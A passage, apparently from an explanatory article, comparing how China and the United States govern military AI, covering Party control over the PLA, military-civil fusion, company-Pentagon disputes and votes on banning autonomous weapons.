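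The Party's ownership of the army also matters, mainly because it limits who can object. Kania noted that the PLA had no career path like that of American military lawyers, who advise commanders on the laws of war, although some Chinese officers wanted lawyers in the chain of command. American politicians and courts can also challenge the Pentagon in public, but nobody outside the Party's leadership can challenge the PLA this way. So if its leaders relax their standards for human control, foreigners may not find out.

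Military-civil fusion makes less difference than its reputation suggests, because the Pentagon also buys AI from private companies and wants to buy more. But in early 2026 American technology companies and the Pentagon openly disagreed over how freely the military could use the companies' AI. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk by disagreeing with the PLA in public.

China also looks more inconsistent partly because its public statements have been closer to what supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain all rejected proposals for a ban, while China said it wanted to ban the weapons' use. In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. If the American and Chinese armed forces fielded identical drones that nobody could recall, the drones would be equally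 dangerous, but only China would be contradicting its diplomats' earlier request that every country ensure "human suspension at any time".
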